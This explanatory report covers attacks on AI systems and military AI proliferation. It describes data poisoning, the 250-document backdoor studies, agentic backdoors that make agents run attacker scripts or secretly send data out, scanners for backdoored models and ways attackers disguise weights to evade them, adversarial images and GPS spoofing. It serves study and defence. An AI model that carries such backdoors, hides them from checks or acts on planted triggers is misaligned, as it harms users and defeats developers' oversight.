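# Preventing systemic AI risks from hacking and data manipulation, and limiting the spread of military AI

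## Background: attacks on AI systems, systemic risk and military AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer systems that produce predictions, text, decisions or actions from data. Most modern ones are built through training, in which a program adjusts a very large set of numbers until the system's outputs fit a collection of examples. This gives them weaknesses that older software lacks. An attacker can change how a system behaves by changing the examples, without altering its code, and can steal years of work by copying one file. Banks, hospitals, government offices and armed forces all use such systems. Attacks on AI could therefore cause many institutions that rely on the same system to fail together, and could spread AI with military uses to states or armed groups that could not have built it themselves.

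### The parts of an AI system

Suppose a bank wants to catch card fraud. Its training data are several years of past payments, each with its amount, time, place and shop, and a label showing whether the customer later reported it as fraud. A training program runs through the data many times and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that turn a payment's details into a score, until most high scores go to payments that customers reported. The bank tests the model on payments left out of training, then connects it to the payment system. Each new payment is now an input, and the model returns a score for it, say 0.93. If the score exceeds a limit of 0.9, the surrounding software holds the payment for an analyst to review.

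In its terminology of attacks on AI, the US standards institute NIST (2025) calls such a detector predictive AI, as opposed to generative AI, which writes text or code. Most industrial uses of AI were still predictive when NIST wrote.

Security specialists divide attacks into three kinds by the damage they do. Integrity attacks make the system give wrong answers that suit the attacker, confidentiality attacks obtain secret information, and availability attacks keep legitimate users from getting timely and reliable service. NIST uses the same division but replaces "confidentiality" with "privacy", a category that includes leaks about both the model itself and the people in the training data.

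The bank does not fully control its training data. A fraud ring can set up a shop, make a few thousand small purchases there with its own cards, and report none of them. The bank labels them all as legitimate, and the next version of the model learns that payments to this shop are safe. This is data poisoning, an attack on integrity that requires tampering with only some of the training examples. A thief who copies the same records breaches the confidentiality of every customer in them. Deleting the records does harm more slowly, because the detector keeps running but the bank cannot retrain it when fraudsters change their habits.

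The weights of a bank's fraud detector are stored in a file. An attacker who copies the file can run the detector on a private computer and test payments until some pass, without the bank noticing, while one who can modify it can add an exception for one account number. A fraud detector's file may be small enough to email, whereas the largest language models take up terabytes.

The model relies on ordinary software, such as the training program, code packages from outside suppliers, and the rule that compares the score with the limit. An intruder who raises the limit from 0.9 to 0.999 disables the detector without changing the model, which still scores every payment correctly. NIST leaves such intrusions to traditional cybersecurity, and its own scheme covers only attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning. This distinction helps specialists, but the bank loses the same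 amount of money from either kind of attack.

The arithmetic runs on chips, in the bank's own server room or at a cloud company. Cutting off access to the chips is an attack on availability and may require only breaking a network connection. Tampering with them before delivery requires physical access or a foothold with a manufacturer. For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts to rate ways of stealing AI know-how. The experts judged that compromising the hardware supply chain is much harder for low-budget attackers than compromising the software supply chain.

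Inputs are the only part of the system that the bank must leave open to strangers. A thief with a stolen card can split a purchase of 900 euros into smaller ones and spend at the hours and in the kinds of shop the card's owner favours, so that the model rates the purchases as low risk. This is an adversarial input, and it does not require breaking into the system. An attacker who can send many queries and see the responses may also be able to work out whether a particular person's records were in the training data, or build an imitation of the model. NIST also describes queries designed to use so much computing time or energy that the service slows down for everyone.

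Users can also trust a system too much or too little. The analyst who reviews held payments may approve whatever the model passes, or may lose trust in the score after a week of false alarms and start ignoring it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025) describes both habits, known as automation bias and algorithm aversion, among military operators. An attacker can deliberately cause algorithm aversion by setting off false alarms.

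If the bank replaces the analyst with a language model that reads customers' messages and can release payments, the input becomes even more dangerous, because the model might wrongly treat a sentence in a message as an instruction (prompt injection) and act on it. The *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE), singles out such systems, called agents, because they often hold elevated credentials and connect to databases and operational tools.

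### Who the attackers are

The fraud ring with its own shop has modest capabilities. To compare attackers, RAND (2024) defined five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, for operations to steal model weights. Each class includes all the capabilities of the classes below it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used the same definitions for the theft of know-how.

| Class | Comparable to | Budget for the operation | Examples |
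|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | Up to $1 million | Major criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies; also insiders |
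| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, for a year, with state resources | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The classes describe operations, so the same organisation can appear in several. An untargeted attack by a skilled group is an OC2 operation, and an automated attack that does the work of ten professionals is OC3, whoever launches it. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only a handful of efforts.

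Insiders don't fit the scale well. A disgruntled employee has nothing close to a million dollars or a team of ten, but already has the access that an outside group would spend months trying to get. At the bank, the insider might be the analyst who knows that the limit is 0.9. RAND puts insiders in OC3 because guarding against them takes about as much investment as guarding against a criminal syndicate. Insiders may also mean no harm, and NCSC-IE includes staff who use AI tools without permission.

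The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted at a workshop thought that even attackers in the lowest class, OC1, could exploit exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and careless employees, since these attacks depend on the defender's mistakes. Only twenty specialists took part, and they judged what was feasible rather than counting actual attacks. The evidence is thinner for the most capable attackers. The experts whom RAND interviewed in 2024 agreed much less about OC4 and OC5 than about the lower classes, and many of those with a national security background said that most operations by highly resourced states never become public.

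### Two meanings of systemic risk

So far one bank has lost money, but suppose forty banks buy the same live feed of data about suspicious phones and accounts, and all their detectors rely on it. An attacker who gets into the feed and marks stolen accounts as safe deceives all forty banks with one intrusion. Shared dependence of this kind creates systemic risk, which in the general sense is the risk that one fault or attack harms many institutions or people at once. NCSC-IE gives a public-sector equivalent, in which the compromise of a single real-time data provider disrupts several public services at the same time.

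The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines systemic risk more narrowly. It uses the usual definition of risk, the probability of a harm combined with its severity, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. But a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", according to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Its effects must be able to spread at scale along the value chain.

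Article 51 of the EU AI Act, reprinted in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Classification of general-purpose AI models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, places a model in that class if technical evaluation shows that it has high-impact capabilities or if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent ones. *Systemic risk* (Sayssa, 2025) explains that the Act presumes a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A single chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 317 years to perform that many. The Commission may change the threshold.

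Forty banks failing together because of the poisoned feed is a systemic event in the everyday sense, but the Act's definition does not cover it, because a fraud detector is not a general-purpose model and falls far below the threshold. Conversely, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations falls under the Act's presumption even if no bank has ever used it. Some cases are harder to classify. If all forty banks ran their customer service on one very large language model and somebody tampered with it, lawyers could argue over whether the danger was "specific to" the model's high-impact capabilities or would have followed from relying on any common supplier.

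### Military AI, dual use and proliferation

Military AI is any AI that armed forces or armed groups use, including a bank's fraud detector if an army runs it on its suppliers' invoices. Persi Paoli and colleagues, who write for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, explicitly include finance and procurement tools in the military domain once a military uses them. Most of the applications they list are not weapons. Commanders use AI to compare plans and analyse targets, intelligence staff use it to search drone footage and satellite images, and logistics officers use it to predict which engine will break down next.

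Weapons get most of the attention in discussions of military AI. An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) says these weapons are commonly described in similar terms, though the states negotiating over them have not agreed on a definition.

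The meaning of "military" is also unclear. Persi Paoli and colleagues point out that some countries' armed forces guard borders, help the police and deliver medical supplies, while others confine theirs to defence and combat. The same border camera system can therefore count as military AI in one country and as a police tool in another.

A technology is dual-use if it has both civilian and military uses. AI is unusually dual-use because the same product may serve both without modification. For example, software that routes delivery vans can also route military supply convoys. Bruun and colleagues nevertheless describe a clear separation at the United Nations between the governance of military AI and that of civilian AI. The scientific panel and global dialogue on AI that the General Assembly set up in 2025 have a mandate for non-military uses only. This separation is based on the user's purpose,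 which can change after the product is sold.

Proliferation is the spread of a military capability to more states or to non-state actors such as insurgents and terrorist groups. Persi Paoli and colleagues identify two ways AI could spread like this. Armed groups can repurpose commercial or freely downloadable tools, and military-grade systems can leak into the illegal market as they become more common. They discuss both mostly as possibilities and don't show how often either happens. Unlike a stolen missile, a copied AI model remains in its owner's possession, so the owner may not know that anyone else has it.

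### Sabotage and theft

Corrupting an AI system harms the owner, who keeps relying on answers that have become wrong, whereas theft can do damage even if the owner's system still works, because someone else gains its capability. Protecting AI systems from theft can therefore also help limit the spread of military AI. According to RAND, a thief who has a model's weights needs only the computing power to run it and knowledge of its architecture (the structure the developers fixed before training), which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. The developer's restrictions and monitoring do not carry over to the stolen copy. The thief also avoids the cost of training, which is far higher than the cost of running the model. RAND's 2024 figures are a reported $78 million to train GPT-4, then one of the leading language models, and an estimated half a cent or less to run such a model for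 a thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

Stolen know-how is harder to put to use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a training recipe is useful only to an actor with the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, although an actor without them can sell it to one that has them. Many thefts also give no one a military capability. The bank's detector, for example, would help a fraudster but not an army trying to find tanks. The models that matter for proliferation are those with a direct military use and general-purpose models whose abilities extend to such uses.

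An enemy can both sabotage and steal a military AI system. Consider a model that recognises vehicles in drone footage. An enemy who slips false examples into its training data might train the model to classify any lorry with a certain mark on the roof as civilian, and the owner's drones would then fly past a column of marked lorries. If the enemy copies the model's weights instead, it can use the model in its own drones, though the copy might not work well there. Persi Paoli and colleagues warn that a system proven in the desert cannot be assumed to work in snow, and this applies to a stolen system as much as to one shared with an ally. The enemy can also use the copy to look for weaknesses in the original, which depends much less on terrain. It can test thousands of paint patterns a night on its own computers until it finds one that stops the original from recognising a vehicle.

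## Poisoned training data

An attacker can get false text into a large language model's training data more easily than the fraud ring that opened its own shop could get false records into a bank's files, because developers collect most of the training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. The attacker doesn't need to know who will download the text or how they will train on it. The hard part is getting enough of it past the developers' filters and making its effect last through the later stages of training.

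### From a web comment to a trained model

Suppose the attacker leaves a comment under a recipe on a blog. Common Crawl, an organisation that archives a large part of the web, copies the page. A model developer downloads the archive, strips each page to plain text, and discards documents that look like spam, are in the wrong language or score badly for quality. The rest goes into pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The developer then fine-tunes the model on a much smaller set of chosen examples to turn it into an assistant, and people start using it.

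Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment would reach the training data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 archived pages. To avoid harming real sites, they posted nothing live and instead replaced comments in the archived copies with short questions and answers. Text-extraction software kept 71.9% of these. The pages then went through the filters behind Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Of these pages, 28.8% passed the rules on matters such as length and repetition, 40.4% of those passed the language check, and 47.1% of the pages still left passed the quality check, leaving about 5.5%. Multiplying the rates for comment sections, text extraction and filtering (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) gives a roughly 0.13% chance that a page picked at random from the archive would carry the attacker's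 comment into the training data.

For comparison, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Graf and colleagues also considered online advertisements, but found that this route doesn't work because the text of an advertisement doesn't appear in the plain text that developers extract.

The damage depends on what the poisoned data teaches. The simplest attack makes the model worse at everything. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, give the example of flipping labels, which at the bank would mean marking random honest payments as fraud and random frauds as honest. The bank would probably notice, because the new detector would do badly on the payments set aside for testing. The fraud ring's shop produces a targeted error, so the detector works as before except on payments to that shop. A backdoor, a hidden behaviour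 that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, is even harder to find. For example, the detector might pass any payment whose reference field contains a particular string. A tester who doesn't know the trigger will almost never type it by chance, so the model's test scores stay normal.

### The 250-document experiments

Until late 2025, researchers usually assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. This was reassuring for developers of large models, because 0.1% of a 260-billion-token dataset is 260 million tokens, which would be hard to insert unnoticed.

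In October 2025 a team from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). The team pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. Each size got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. It scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

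Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary text, followed by a short trigger string and 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. The intended backdoor was a crude denial of service: the model would write normally until it met the trigger, then produce gibberish. To measure the effect, Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of the models' output, a measure of how unpredictable text is, with and without the trigger. A rise of more than 50 already meant visibly broken text. By the end of training, 250 poisoned documents produced a rise of more than 200 at every model size, while 100 were too few for the attack to work.

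The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total. That is 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens in the largest training run and 0.007% of the 6 billion in the smallest. Souly and colleagues give 0.0035% for their 600-million-parameter model, based on its standard run of 12 billion tokens. The poisoned share is 43 times smaller in the largest run than in the smallest, but the backdoor works about equally well in both.

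One plausible reason is that clean text does little to undo the poisoning. The trigger hardly ever appears in ordinary documents, so a larger dataset adds few examples of what should follow it. Larger models also learn more from each example, as Souly and colleagues point out, which may offset any dilution.

They also tested a different behaviour by continuing the pretraining of a partly trained model of 6.9 billion parameters, from the open Pythia family, with documents that switched from English to German after a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on predicted the attack's success far better than their share of the training data did. Packing many poisoned examples into the same training step made each less effective, so the team suspected that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data to learn a backdoor.

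Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, and an attacker would need another way to insert poisoned examples, such as through a dishonest contractor who writes examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples required. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and the German backdoor, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% at all three dataset sizes they tried. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) summarizes earlier studies in which tens of examples were enough.

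For the GPT-3.5 results the team fitted a formula, in which n is the number of training examples and β the number of poisoned ones:

success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Solving for β shows that the attack depends only weakly on n. Raising n from 1,000 examples to 100,000 increases the required β by about five, whatever success rate the attacker wants. Souly and colleagues warn against extending this formula to datasets of trillions of tokens, because many other formulas would fit the same points.

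### What the number leaves open

The figure of 250 documents applies to one backdoor, which makes a model produce gibberish, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues against applying it more widely, because the leading models are much larger and producing gibberish is very different from stealing data. Gibberish is probably about the easiest behaviour to teach, since the model only has to stop making sense. Souly and colleagues themselves left open whether subtler behaviour needs more documents, and whether backdoors survive the training that turns a raw model into a product.

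The 250-document figure also doesn't apply directly to web comments. Graf and colleagues use it to estimate an attacker's workload. At their 0.13% rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the data. A program can skip pages without a comment section, so by the same figures the attacker would have to post only about 6,300 comments, if the sites allowed it. But the test comments averaged 37.5 words, perhaps 50 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 3% as much text as the documents in the October 2025 experiments. Neither team tested whether so little text would be enough.

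*SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned an agent on pairs of conversations that were identical except that the poisoned copy carried a 2026 date and an extra call to a software tool, which sent data out. The user saw the same reply either way. The attack's success again tracked the absolute number of poisoned examples. When poisoned examples outnumbered benign ones, however, the agent made the extra call even without the 2026 date, which would make the attack harder to hide.

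The evidence on pretraining is less clear. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a backdoor more dangerous than one that produces gibberish. It would make an agent download a script from the attacker's address and run it on the user's machine, and the attacker could rewrite the script at any time. The researchers pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the data poisoned, then gave every model clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful actions).

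Hu and colleagues used two triggers. One was a string of rare punctuation marks, which the attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could turn up naturally on a targeted company's computers. They gave the agent 32 attempts at each request and counted the attack as successful if the malicious command appeared at least once. With the file path, the success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. With the rare string, it rose only from 2.1% to 10.5%. On a standard set of ordinary requests, the poisoned models never produced the command.

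Here, however, a poisoned share of 0.1% means about 500,000 documents, far more than 250. When the team cut the number to 2,500 for the 4-billion-parameter model, the rare string worked on 1.4% of requests. Those 2,500 short documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more poisoned text than Souly and colleagues used to break a 13-billion-parameter model completely. So a more complex behaviour that also has to survive later training seems to need more poison, but the evidence is thin. The 1.4% comes from a single run, and a run with twenty times as much poison scored only 0.8%, so chance clearly played a part. The team also did not try the much stronger file-path trigger at these low doses.

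### Provenance and filtering

The easiest defence is to check that nobody has changed the data since the developer approved it. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the code. A developer can store the hash of every file in a dataset, then recompute the hashes before training to check that they still match.

Some datasets are only lists of web addresses. Carlini and colleagues showed in earlier work, which Graf and colleagues describe, that an attacker can buy expired addresses on such a list and put new content there. Everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the attacker's version. If the list also contained a hash of each page, developers could detect and discard changed pages, but they would also lose pages whose owners had only corrected a spelling mistake. Hashing can't detect a malicious comment that was already on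 the page when the dataset's makers first copied it, because the hash would be computed with the comment included.

Provenance tracking goes further by recording where each text came from, when, and who could have edited it. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the page's own text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of the same page from different dates to find recent additions. They do not test these measures. Most developers would lose little by dropping comments, but forums and wikis consist entirely of what users post, so dropping those would remove a good deal of useful text. Openness about provenance can also help attackers, because makers of open datasets publish their sources and filters, and an attacker can test an attack against the same filters.

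Filters remove suspicious documents whatever their source, but an attacker needs only a few to get through. If 250 poisoned documents are enough and 10,000 reach the filter, it has to catch more than 97.5% of them, while wrongly discarding as little as possible of a dataset with many millions of documents. The filters that Graf and colleagues tested were built to remove junk, and there was no sign that they detected attacks. About 5.5% of pages with planted comments got through, compared with 7.2% of pages with natural comments.

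Gibberish poison is easier to remove than plausible false claims. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it, and Graf and colleagues found that rewriting erased gibberish poison but preserved about two thirds of planted false claims. The best-known experiment used gibberish, so its attack is one of the easiest to clean up.

Hu and colleagues compared two ways of writing the poisoned data. One copied the form of a chat in which a user's message contained the trigger and the reply contained the malicious command. The other stated the rule linking the trigger to the command in ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a software change. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the prose version succeeded on 92.7% of requests, compared with 3.2% for the chat version. A filter that looks for odd strings or chat formatting would miss the prose version.

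In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from training data that may contain no visible trace of it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, which Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. They instructed a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes chose cats and even imitated the teacher's enthusiasm. The effect appeared reliably in models from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 series, and also in an open-weight model. Reading or filtering the data may therefore not be enough to protect a developer who trains on another model's output.

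Researchers disagree about how far the effect reaches. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small set of added numbers instead of all the weights. If that's right, subliminal learning is a much greater threat to companies that adapt models this way than to pretraining. A fondness for cats is also much simpler to pass on than a backdoor activated by a trigger.

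### Scanning the finished model

A company that downloads an open-weight model usually can't inspect the training data, so it has to look for backdoors in the model itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft built to do this. The scanner relies on backdoored models' tendency to memorise the examples that created the backdoor.

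The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a conversation and lets it continue freely, 510 times with different settings. A backdoored model often reproduces pieces of its poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects fragments that recur in these outputs and places each in front of ordinary requests. When a fragment is a real trigger, the model's processing of the request draws very little on the trigger's tokens, the output becomes less varied, and it differs sharply from the output without the fragment. The scanner combines these signs into a score and ranks the fragments. It doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of one often activates the backdoor. In one very small model, a single token of a five-token trigger did so about half the time.

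According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models are too few to rule out a high false alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still make no errors on 13 of them about a quarter of the time, and it would raise about 10,000 false alarms on a platform with 100,000 clean models.

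These tests also used the kind of poisoned models that suit the method. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the attacker planted the backdoor by fine-tuning, so their results are little evidence of whether the method would catch one planted through a few hundred documents in a pretraining dataset. Microsoft adds in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, and that it needs the model's files, so it can't check models that customers can only reach over the internet. It also isn't meant to find malicious code in those files, which is a job for ordinary malware scanners.

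Some methods find phrases related to a backdoor's trigger but not the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes one such method. For a well-known test backdoor whose trigger contains the word "DEPLOYMENT", it ranked phrases about deployment first. For another, triggered by two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, it pointed to role-play as an archaic character. None of the phrases set off either backdoor, but they would give a tester an idea of where to look.

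Triggers defined by their meaning rather than by a fixed string are also hard to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues tested an easier version of the task, in which the defender already knows the harmful behaviour and only has to find what triggers it, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They found the triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

An attacker who knows how a scanner works can also hide a backdoor from it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a scan that reads a model's weights without running the model. In tests on two small models, the scan recovered part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, but none of it in the 16 backdoors where the attacker knew how the scan worked and disguised the weights. The disguise did not always weaken the backdoor, which still worked every time in the eight models disguised with random noise.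 Published detection rates therefore mostly apply to attackers who don't know how the scan works.

### Training the backdoor away

If a developer can't find a backdoor, further training on clean data might remove it anyway. Here the experiments disagree.

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo models with the German backdoor on German questions with English answers. Training on 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. The same treatment brought the rate close to zero in the Pythia models. However, this training teaches the exact opposite of the backdoor, so a developer would need to know what the backdoor does to use it. Clean data unrelated to the backdoor also worked, but more slowly. When the poisoned data came at the start of fine-tuning, the Llama backdoor almost disappeared after 100,000 clean examples.

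Graf and colleagues found that a planted preference also faded. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data with text favouring one company over another, such as Citroën over Renault. A 1.3-billion-parameter model then preferred the attacker's choice 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After ordinary fine-tuning, the gap between poisoned and clean models shrank from 19 percentage points to 2.6. Larger models in the experiment kept less of the effect than smaller ones.

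Hu and colleagues found the reverse in their experiments with agents, where the largest model kept its backdoor best. The backdoor's success rate was 92.0% after the first stage of clean fine-tuning and 92.7% at the end of all training. They attribute this to the poisoned documents teaching the model a supposed fact that clean examples of good behaviour never contradict. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors survived several kinds of safety training, and training against attacks made them harder to detect. Souly and colleagues draw a milder lesson from the same work, that fine-tuning on good examples was the most effective remedy, especially in smaller models.

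These studies differ in the hidden behaviour, the wording of the poison and the later training, so it's hard to say which of the three determines the outcome. A developer shouldn't count on clean training to remove a backdoor that nobody has identified. Retraining from scratch is expensive, and it is certain to work only if the developer first finds the poisoned documents, since training on the same data would create the same backdoor. Hu and colleagues conclude that it is more practical to check an agent's commands before they run, for example by asking a person to approve the risky ones.

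### A guarantee by vote

All of these defences can fail against an attack their designers didn't foresee. Another method gives a mathematical guarantee that holds whatever the poisoned examples contain. Levine and Feizi published a version of it in 2021, which Li and colleagues classify as a training-time defence.

Suppose the bank divides its past payments into 1,000 separate parts and trains a small fraud detector on each. A fixed rule assigns each record to a part based on its content, so adding a record changes only one part. All 1,000 detectors vote on each new payment. Say 700 vote "fraud", 250 vote "legitimate" and 50 vote "unclear".

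Each false record the attacker adds can corrupt at most one detector. At worst, that detector switches its vote from "fraud" to "legitimate", which narrows the gap by two votes. If the leading answer has n1 votes and the next has n2, the attacker therefore needs about (n1 − n2)/2 poisoned records to change the result, which here is (700 − 250)/2 = 225. With 224 records, "fraud" still leads 476 to 474, and with 225 the vote is tied at 475 each. Making "unclear" win would take even more records because it starts with fewer votes. Altering an existing record can corrupt two detectors, because the old version may disappear from one part of the training data while the new version appears in another.

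The guarantee covers one payment at a time and gives little protection to a payment on which the detectors are closely divided. The fraud ring could also exceed the guarantee's limit of 225, since it made a few thousand purchases in its own shop.

The numbers are much worse for large language models. To rule out any effect from 250 poisoned documents, the leading answer must beat the runner-up by more than 500 votes, which takes at least 501 models even if they all agree. Dividing 260 billion tokens among 501 models leaves about 519 million tokens for each. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a 26-million-parameter model, which would be far less capable than the 13-billion-parameter model the developer wanted. Giving each model a full-sized dataset would take 501 times as much text and computing power. At the $78 million RAND cites for training GPT-4, 501 models would cost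 about $39 billion. The developer would then have to run all 501 models to answer every question.

Voting also works better for choosing between a few fixed answers than for writing text. Two models can give equally good replies to the same question without sharing a sentence, so the developer would have to make the models vote on every token. The method is practical for a small fraud detector, which takes little time to train and has only a few possible answers.

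## False data fed to systems in use

A model trained on clean data still gives wrong answers if it receives false information in use. The enemy of the drone fleet described earlier can repaint its lorries, broadcast a false position to the drones, or publish a false report where an analyst's language model will find it, without touching the training data or breaking into a computer.

### Altered images

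A recognition model on a drone converts the brightness values of a picture's pixels into a score for "military vehicle". A much simplified model might multiply each of 10,000 brightness values, all between 0 and 1, by a weight of either +0.05 or −0.05 and add the results. A picture of a tank scores 3, which the model converts into a probability of 95%. An attacker who knows the weights darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0005, but together they lower it by 5, to −2, which means a probability of 12%. A person comparing the two pictures would see no difference. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.05, so testing the model on noisy pictures doesn't reveal the weakness.

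Real models are more complicated than this sum, but they respond to small changes similarly enough for the attack to work. Li and colleagues explain that an attacker with full knowledge of the model can calculate the alteration, while one who can only send queries can still search for it.

An enemy in the field can alter only the vehicle, not the image inside a drone's camera, and the alteration has to work from different distances and angles, in different light, and under dust. Physical attacks therefore use bold patterns instead of invisible changes. In a 2018 laboratory demonstration, MIT researchers 3D-printed a plastic turtle that an image model classified as a rifle from most angles.

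The known military examples are cruder than the calculated pattern on the turtle. Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a test by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which engineers spent six days training a system to detect approaching Marines. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. They knew nothing about the model's weights, but they moved or looked unlike the people in its training data. Russian crews have also laid car tyres on the wings of parked bombers. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, described this as a way to confuse image recognition. Neither example shows how often such tricks work in combat.

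The damage depends on which mistake the model makes. If it fails to detect a tank, the tank survives. If it mistakes a decoy for a real target, its users waste fire, as the attacker intended. If it mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, the people on board may die.

One defence, adversarial training, repeatedly creates altered pictures during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. In a 2018 paper, Madry and colleagues tested it on small everyday photographs. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from about 95% to 87%. Under a strong attack, the adversarially trained model classified about 46% of pictures correctly, while an ordinary model got almost none right.

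Another defence, randomised smoothing, comes with a guarantee. The system adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If the leading answer has probability p1 among the noisy copies and the runner-up has p2, no alteration smaller than R can change the result:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p1) − Φ⁻¹(p2))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.25, p1 = 0.9 and p2 = 0.1, R is about 0.32. The invisible attack on the tank picture has size 1.0, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. A painted pattern that changes 400 pixels by 0.5 each has size 10. Raising σ enough to cover that would add so much noise that the tank would be unrecognizable.

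### False satellite positions

Recognising a tank is little use unless the drone can also locate it. A satellite navigation receiver calculates its own position from radio signals that state when and where each satellite sent them. The signals travel about 300 metres per microsecond, so each signal's delay gives the distance to its satellite. The receiver needs at least four satellites because it has four unknowns: its three coordinates and the error of its clock.

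A spoofer transmits imitation satellite navigation signals with slightly different timing. The real signals come from about 20,000 kilometres away and arrive extremely weak, so a modest transmitter nearby can overpower them. The format of civilian signals is public, and most of them carry no proof of origin, so the receiver calculates a position from the imitations as it would from the real ones. Jamming drowns out the signals, and the receiver usually reports that it has lost its position, whereas a spoofed receiver reports a wrong position without warning.

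Suppose a drone correctly recognises a tank 400 metres north of a village, but a spoofer has shifted the drone's calculated position 400 metres to the south. The drone then reports the tank's coordinates as the middle of the village. Improving the recognition model would not prevent this error.

Field evidence is much stronger for false GPS signals than for altered images. In 2013 researchers from the University of Texas at Austin used false GPS signals to steer a yacht off course in the Mediterranean, with its owner's consent. Since 2023 airline crews flying near the wars in eastern Europe and the Middle East have regularly reported that their navigation systems showed false positions. These cases show that ordinary receivers accept false signals, but not how often false positions mislead military AI.

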